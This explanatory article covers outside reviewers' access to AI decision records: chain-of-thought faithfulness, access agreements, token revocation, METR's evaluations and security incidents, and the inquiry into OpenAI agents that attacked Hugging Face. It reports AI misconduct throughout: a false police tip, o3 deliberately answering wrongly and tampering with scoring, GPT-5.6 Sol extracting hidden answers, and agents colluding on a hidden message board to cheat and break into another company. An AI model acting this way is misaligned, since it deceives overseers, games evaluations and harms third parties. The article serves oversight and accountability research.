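# Giving outside reviewers limited, temporary access to AI decision records

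## What AI decision records are, and what an access agreement decides

An AI decision record is any stored trace of what an AI system did and why. This includes the prompts the system received, the text it produced, the actions it took through other software, the reasoning it wrote along the way, and related logs and internal test results. The system's developer, the company that built it, usually holds all of these records. Reviewers (outside evaluators, auditors, researchers and court-appointed experts) need them to check what developers say about safety. When a developer gives reviewers access, a contract called an access agreement normally sets what they may examine, for how long, and what they may tell the public.

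### The layers of a transcript

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Its developer, Anthropic, was running it as an agent, a system that takes actions on its own, in an automated test on live websites. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic told the police in October, and they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

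The police therefore had only the output, a few sentences typed into a form, while Anthropic had the logs of the run. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions and their results. The details Anthropic disclosed show how much the other layers add.

The first layer of a decision record is the prompt. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who reads the prompt can see that part of the fault lay in the instructions.

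The next part of the record is the tool calls (the agent's requests to software such as a web browser) and the results the software returns. The important result here is the police webpage, because it shows that the model invented a claim. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

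A reviewer would look for the cause in the written reasoning. The model might have thought the form was a harmless exercise, or it might have understood that detectives would read the tip and sent it anyway. Those two faults produce the same output but need different fixes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the reasoning settled such a question. From the scores alone, OpenAI's model o3 would have seemed not to know the answers on a physics test, but it wrote during the test that doing too well would bring a penalty and so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

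Routine details in a log can matter too. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, count timestamps, token usage, error codes and earlier test scores as parts of a log. They mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety benchmark, exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This gave the model a sign that it was being tested, which researchers discovered only later.

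Complete logs can also reveal errors in a published benchmark score. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs of 13 models on an airline customer-service benchmark, which measures how often an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but the logs showed that simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

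No reviewer can read every record. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives an idea of the volume at one developer. Reviewers have to sample or use automated searches, and both miss relevant records. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals by keyword, they found that models often refused in words that were not on the list. Whoever chooses the sample or writes the search therefore strongly influences what a review can find.

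### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it generates each token through a large numerical computation that people cannot read directly. Its written reasoning, or chain of thought, is part of that text. The model takes this reasoning as input when it writes the answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it may leave out other influences. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reports the factors that actually influenced the answer.

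In the usual test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a remark that the user prefers it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of mentions ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

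These rates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Answering an exam question with a planted hint is also very different from an agent's work over several hours. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether the model's continuation follows them. It finds that the causal role of the text depends on the task's difficulty.

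Imperfect reasoning text is still far better than none. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had worked, and found that they differed in whether they mentioned the hint in 55.4 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that mentioned hints most often in Young's test, the figure was 92.5 percent, which suggests that its answers left out most of what its reasoning disclosed. This is why reviewers ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning before anyone summarizes or edits it. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

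How weak a model's reasoning is as evidence of its intent depends partly on training. If training rewards or penalizes what the reasoning contains, the model may learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidental training of this kind in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and argues that it significantly lowers confidence in that model's reasoning as a sign of intent. A reviewer deciding how far to trust a transcript may therefore also need the developer's training records, which developers guard more closely.

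### What each side keeps private

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what developers protect. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, come first because they cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and anyone who steals them has the model. Details of the architecture and training methods would help competitors. Training data may contain private material or expose the company to copyright claims. Details of safeguards would help people get around them. Developers also restrict unreleased versions that lack safeguards, because these will answer harmful requests.

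Decision records can reveal several kinds of sensitive information at once. Logs of ordinary use contain users' conversations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) accepts user privacy, security and intellectual property as legitimate reasons to hesitate over giving access, but argues that technical tools have made them poor reasons to refuse outright. Transcripts of internal safety tests may include information about specific pathogens or working methods of defeating a safeguard, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety evidence.

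Reviewers also have secrets to protect, especially their unpublished tests. Most reach a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can in principle log every question. If those questions enter the training data, the next model may score well because it has memorized them. Knowing a test's method can be enough to make its results misleading. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognized official emissions test conditions and behaved differently outside them. Some developers offer to retain no data from a reviewer's session, but the reviewer may be unable to verify this.

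Reviewers also need to protect their independence, which money and friendships can both weaken. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the evaluation nonprofit METR too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

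Bucknall and colleagues describe the problem in set notation. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires. If these overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), the two sides have a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the owner also wants to see some of the evaluator's secrets (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). Developers rarely need the test questions themselves, but they do want proof that a reviewer is staying within agreed limits, and watching the reviewer work reveals the questions.

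The evidence that would best support a finding is often the evidence the developer most wants to keep private. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the basis for the estimate on trust.

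### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Much of the debate about reviewers has concerned access to the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took terms for types of model access from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access for everything around the model. The table combines their definitions with the risks that Charnock and colleagues describe. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, and gradients measure how its output would change if its internal numbers changed.

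| Access | What the reviewer can do | What it adds | Main worry for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study outputs | Evidence of how the system behaves | Exposure of dangerous outputs |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as token probabilities or activations | More precise estimates, stronger attacks | Reverse-engineering of the design |
| White-box | See weights, activations and gradients, and retrain the model | Search for dormant abilities, study of internal mechanisms | Theft or reconstruction of the weights |
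| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing of faults to the developer's decisions | Loss of trade secrets, leaks of hazardous detail |

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the known voluntary audits of leading systems had mostly been black-box. They compared black-box auditing to judging software without reading or changing its source code. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so a reviewer can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a rare trigger sets off. A black-box reviewer also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. To address the risk of theft, they proposed letting reviewers run their own procedures on the model while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

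*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk, and shows how the system would actually behave. It argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. That is compatible with the other position, which describes access beyond this minimum. In practice, access has stayed close to the minimum, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still found access to internals, source code and internal test results highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

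The labels are also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought within black-box access and some retraining within grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve retraining for white-box access or its server-based equivalent. And the three "box" terms have little to do with decision records. A reviewer could have all of a model's weights but no log of what it did last month, or could read thousands of internal transcripts without ever prompting the model.

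### The terms of an access agreement

An access agreement has to settle seven matters, in writing or by default:

- Who enters: which people or organizations, and what ties to the developer they may have.
- Which records: the scope, meaning the questions, dates, systems and kinds of record open to them.
- Where they work: in the developer's offices, over a remote connection, in a secure enclave (isolated hardware that shields its contents from the machine's operator), or in a data clean room that returns only permitted results.
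- For how long.
- What may leave: notes, quotations, statistics, whole transcripts or only conclusions.
- Who may publish, and who may redact.
- Who can end the access, and on what grounds.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A reviewer can run existing tests in a week, but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

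An access agreement can restrict what reviewers publish about their own discoveries. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One defines the company's confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work the tester creates or discovers by using them. Under that wording, a tester's own discovery about an unreleased model is confidential, and the tester needs written approval to publish it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review.

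A redaction right is narrower. The reviewer publishes, but the developer may first remove specified kinds of information. How much readers can conclude from the redacted version depends on whether anyone independent has seen the missing text. Anthropic said it would show some external reviewers the passages redacted from a 2026 risk report of its own and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer can also publish a redaction statement saying whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions.

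The power to end access affects every other term of an agreement. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke at will any authority METR has over it. Bucknall and colleagues see the same weakness in voluntary agreements generally, because a developer that dislikes a reviewer's conditions can walk away without repercussions.

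## Temporary access to unreleased models

When an access agreement sets an end date, the developer usually enforces it with a temporary credential, a piece of data that lets a reviewer's computer reach a model or a set of records for a limited time. Reviewers often test unreleased models this way. They send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another, and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

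The nonprofit METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations METR has done, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12 of them. METR did the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement.

### How a temporary credential works

Before temporary credentials came into use, a website that needed someone's data from another service often asked for that person's password. The website then logged in as that person and took whatever data its operators considered necessary, according to IDPro, an association of digital-identity specialists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that represents a limited permission.

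A developer might give an evaluator 20 working days to prompt one unreleased model and read the resulting transcripts on the developer's server. The process would start with an identity check. A password alone is weak protection because a thief can use it from anywhere. METR requires its own staff to log in with FIDO2, which uses a cryptographic key held on a physical device, and accepts logins to most services only from preapproved computers.

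Once the evaluator has logged in, an authorization server issues a token with a defined scope. Here, the token would allow only prompts to the one model and downloads of the evaluator's own transcripts. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US federal agencies, recommends that tokens state both their scope and their audience, meaning the service that should accept them. These limits reduce what a thief can do with a stolen token.

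The evaluator's software attaches an access token to every request, and the developer's server checks the token before answering. The server logs who asked for what and when, so the developer can see whether the evaluator is staying within scope.

An access token usually lasts for minutes or hours, even when the evaluator's permission lasts for weeks. Each time one expires, the software uses a second credential, called a refresh token, to get another. When the 20-day permission ends, the authorization server stops issuing access tokens. The developer can end access sooner by revoking the permission.

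How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the design of the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is only a reference number, so the server that holds the transcripts must check it with the authorization server at every request. Once the developer revokes the permission, the next request fails, though there may be a short delay while the revocation reaches every server. In the other, a self-contained token carries its own permissions and expiry time, so the transcript server can approve a request without contacting the authorization server. The transcript server will not receive notice of a revocation unless the developer builds an extra connection to send it.

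For example, suppose a self-contained token lasts 15 minutes, and the developer withdraws access at 5:00 p.m., just after the evaluator's software has received a new one. The token keeps working until 5:15, and a script that downloads four transcripts a second could collect 3,600 of them in that time. If a token issued at time t₀ lasts for a period L, and the developer withdraws access at time t_r before the token expires, the token keeps working for another t₀ + L − t_r. This gap cannot exceed L, and it averages half of L if the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the token's life.

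| Type of token | Longest gap after withdrawal | Transcripts exposed at four a second |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, lasts 8 hours | 8 hours | 115,200 |
| Self-contained, lasts 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 3,600 |
| Reference number, 5-second delay between servers | 5 seconds | 20 |

The drawback of reference tokens is extra traffic. If the script ran for eight hours on each of the 20 days, the transcript server would have to check with the authorization server about 2.3 million times, while 15-minute tokens would need only 640 renewals. The extra traffic matters to a service with millions of users, but four checks a second is a tiny load for a modern server. A developer protecting an unreleased model therefore has little reason to accept the 15-minute gap.

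When a token can't be revoked immediately, its lifetime is the main limit on the damage. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft sets a baseline lifetime and allows flexibility for systems that can revoke tokens or detect that someone has stolen them. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that some systems can revoke only the refresh token, so any access token already issued keeps working until it expires.

Suddenly revoking access can also damage the evaluation. An agent may work on a single task for hours, and if it loses access partway through, the incomplete transcript may be useless for measuring what the model can do.

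### What revocation cannot recover

Revoking a reviewer's access stops future requests but does not remove material the reviewer already has. When a reviewer tests a model over an API, the reviewer's computers normally save the answers as they arrive. METR, for instance, keeps transcripts from unreleased models on its own evaluation platform. Those transcripts, along with any notes and copies, remain after the credential expires.

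Developers rely on contracts to protect confidential information after access ends, so a few weeks of access can create obligations that last for years. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, the duty of confidentiality lasts for two years after each disclosure or, for trade secrets, as long as the information remains a trade secret. The duty ends early if the information becomes public through no fault of the recipient. The recipient may also disclose information when a law or court requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let the other party take part in the proceedings.

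Reviewers' knowledge is the hardest thing to control, because they can't forget what they learned. Even an innocent remark can reveal something if the listener knows the speaker has inside access. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a particular component, but they should not say that no company has a model close to doing some task, because listeners could take this as news about unreleased models.

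The same policy warns against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which METR may have inside knowledge. It also warns staff that denying access can reveal information. If someone asks a METR employee about four companies' new models, and the employee denies having access to three but declines to answer about the fourth, the listener can guess that the employee has access to the fourth.

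An expiry date on access helps against someone who would need weeks to download a large set of transcripts or reconstruct a model from its answers. It does little to protect a release date or a key training idea, which a reviewer can remember after reading one sentence. To protect those, a developer has to rely on limiting what the reviewer can see and on trusting the reviewer.

### What three evaluations could establish

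METR's evaluations of OpenAI's o3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 differed in what the developer provided.

| | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Earlier versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini | The final version, a "railfree" version, and access with the raw chain of thought | API access |
| Information from the developer | Some internal test results, with help interpreting them | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores, information about internal incidents | A small amount about the model's capabilities |
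| METR's tests | Tasks measuring general autonomy | A standard suite of software tasks | 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and one open-ended research task |

METR evaluated o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to the system card (a document describing a model's safety tests) that OpenAI (2025) published with the models. This was short, although METR had received a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February 2025. METR's main result was an estimate that o3 could complete, with 50 percent reliability, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon.

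METR also found in the transcripts that o3 tried to exploit the scoring in roughly 1 percent of all task attempts. In one task, which asked the model to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time.

METR could not rule out that o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. It noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs, but a model could sandbag without showing it there. According to OpenAI's summary of the evaluation, detecting sandbagging reliably will probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. METR did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk, but it held that testing a fully trained model gives outsiders only limited assurance about safety.

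The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fourteen months later filled part of this gap because OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought. It also provided a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, which helps a reviewer tell what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. But the main measurement went badly because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

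The estimated time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

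Someone who saw only the task scores would have gotten the highest figure, more than twenty times the standard estimate. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Part of the problem was that the suite had too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on evidence that OpenAI had produced and selected.

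METR learned of internal incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehavior, which let it comment on the model's behavior as well as its abilities. It found these reports somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to detect and disclose such behavior would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. That inference is reasonable for faults this obvious, but weaker for a model that hides them well. METR acknowledged that a test before release can't establish whether future models are only becoming better at avoiding detection. To find out, reviewers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

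The terms of publication limited the evaluation too. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was about confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

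To get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks. Finding an upper bound requires tasks that the model reliably fails. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in the open-ended research task. Those weaknesses were not consistent enough to establish an upper bound.

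More days of API access alone would not have solved this problem, because METR had run out of ready-to-use tasks that were hard enough. METR had the same difficulty in 2024, when it could not confidently put an upper bound on the abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview. Without an upper bound for Mythos 5, it again relied on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of evidence from the developer. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend and "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

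### The Frontier Risk Report

Each of the three evaluations covered a particular model at about the time of its release. But developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and a model can cause harm during that period. In early 2026, METR therefore tried assessing companies rather than individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from February 16 to March 16.

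The project asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence.

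Next, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous. METR then wrote the public report, which is over 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

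For the Frontier Risk Report, a company could withhold its own information but could not block METR's conclusions about the industry. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks after the report came out.

A company could also leave the project silently and for any reason until it approved the inclusion of any of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. If companies with worse findings were more likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was. METR offered the option to leave to protect its working relationships with the companies, and it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

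Those relationships also influenced the text. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it discloses that it uses significant free access to their models. It also needs their cooperation to do this kind of work.

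In the public report's redaction statement, METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR acknowledges that its judgment was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a specific notice. Readers can use the statement as evidence that the conclusions survived the redactions, but they can't check how strong the missing evidence was.

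METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against a company's efforts to stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access with allowing METR to state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This was an advance on the Mythos 5 evaluation, which found no upper bound from testing. The finding applied only to February and March, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Companies would therefore have to grant such access repeatedly for the assessment to stay useful.

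METR has since published other kinds of assessment, including reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports.

### How METR protects what it receives

A reviewer that works with several competing developers has to keep each developer's secrets from the public and from the other developers. METR's policy, as described in February 2026, assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Document labels and chat channel names show the level, so staff don't have to remember it.

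The tightest restrictions apply to unreleased models. When a developer gives METR access to one, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the company the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can prompt it or see its answers, and the evaluation platform restricts transcripts to the same group. These researchers also work in a separate copy of METR's analysis code that colleagues outside the evaluation can't open.

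Much of the policy concerns ordinary carelessness. An employee might discuss a model in a room with poor soundproofing, or put a company's name in the title of a calendar event that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them.

Software provides a second layer of protection. METR's internal network authorizes each request to a model separately, and most of its systems send their logs to a central monitoring service. That service looks for signs of stolen accounts and unauthorized access to data, and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. Periodic reviews catch permissions that METR should have removed earlier.

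In a later account of its security, METR (2026) also describes four broad categories of company data, from least to most sensitive. The first is published material. The second covers unpublished results from public models and the keys for using those models. The third covers outputs from private models, any hidden chain of thought, and the credentials that give access to them. The fourth includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR puts information barriers around the last two categories and lets its researchers work more freely with the others.

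### The security incidents of March and May 2026

In March 2026, within a few months of these arrangements, an attacker broke into a personal cloud server where a METR researcher was running AI agents. The researcher had no access to sensitive data. The server was reachable from the internet through a login page, but a flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently switched off the login requirement and left the server open for several days. The attacker got an agent to reveal a key to METR's account for public models and set up lasting access to the server.

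Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR didn't notice at first because its normal evaluations also use models heavily and produce many odd error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't see a rising bill, and spending limits couldn't be set on such keys at the time.

The loss averaged about $29,000 a day over three weeks. A key that expired after a day could have ended the theft early, but the attacker also had continuing access to the server. If the server had renewed its key automatically, the attacker could probably have taken the new one too. METR needed to detect the intrusion and shut down the server as well as replace the key. It has since shortened the life of its credentials, added spending alerts where possible, and begun monitoring for unusual use of keys.

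The second incident came closer to the records that developers worry about. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents extensively to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their login details.

During the same period, a bug allowed people to query a database through METR's public transcript viewer and reach unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold only material about non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the system offline and paid a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same system, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data.

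After the warning about the hackers, METR shut down nearly all its public services and suspended internal access to sensitive data while it investigated, but a few days later it restored the vulnerable system without noticing the bug. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems. It has also hired a security lead and paid an outside firm to run more test attacks.

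The two incidents support part of the developers' case for caution. Attackers may target a reviewer because of its access, and a reviewer's security can fail even when its written policy is careful. In February, METR described its rule that only a model's evaluators could see that model's transcripts. By May, someone had put some sensitive outputs in the wrong database, where outsiders could in principle have reached them.

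These incidents are weaker evidence for refusing access altogether. After an investigation with its security consultants, METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either one. The damage in March was limited because public and sensitive credentials were separate, so the stolen key opened only models that anyone could already pay to use. The May exposure should concern developers more, because it involved transcripts that METR had already stored, which revoking its credentials would not have protected. A developer can reduce that risk by requiring reviewers to delete transcripts after an agreed period, or by keeping the records on its own systems and having reviewers work there.

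## Six days at OpenAI: the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to examine how its AI agents had broken into another company. OpenAI kept its records on its own systems.

### The incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. The following Tuesday, OpenAI said the attacker was a group of its own models that had escaped a controlled test (Fortune, 2026). In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

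The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, because the specified weakness did not lead to the flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

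These figures come from the outside inquiry's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, took part under a contract with METR.

### The seven questions

The reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work that evening. It limited them to seven questions:

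1. Which models took part in the attack? Did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and did it intend any of them for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
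7. Did the design of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehavior?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question is reasonable, and the reviewers found that the impossible tasks did push agents to look for ways to cheat. It also shifts some attention from the models to the test.

Under the agreement, the reviewers could not investigate whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

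OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to its internal software store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Nearly all the records the reviewers saw dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI gave them one transcript from before July 6, the day it replaced the software store and erased the messages on it. In that transcript, the agent discovers a message board that other agents are already using, so the practice had begun before the inquiry's first day.

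On August 5, while the inquiry was under way, OpenAI researchers said at the Black Hat security conference that the activity dated back to May, when agents in different hacking tests began leaving each other messages, according to the Center for AI Safety. They also described agents breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. Both periods remained outside the inquiry's scope.

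Within these limits, the reviewers had more help than a remote evaluator usually gets. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers who were investigating the incident. They read raw chains of thought and could ask OpenAI for more data, but they could not search its systems themselves. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the reviewers valued at about $400,000.

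The reviewers had no access to the model that ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, an unreleased research model that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model". The other 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Without the research model, the reviewers could only study what it had written in July, which made questions about motive much harder to answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason for it. An investigator can test competing explanations by running the model again under changed conditions. For example, the reviewers might have given the model an ExploitGym task that it could solve, or told it explicitly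 that other companies' systems were off limits, and then checked whether it still joined an attack.

### How the evidence grew

OpenAI planned a single visit of two days, then invited the reviewers back twice. Each visit added evidence or time that changed the report.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | The full message board arrived late on the last day |
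| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the attack-related activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Many transcripts had small gaps |

The 1.2 million entries amounted to far fewer messages, because agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They decoded 4,489 of the files but inspected many fewer.

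An OpenAI employee had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A search like this finds the agents that discussed the attack most openly, but it is much less likely to find an agent that supplied a useful tool without mentioning the target.

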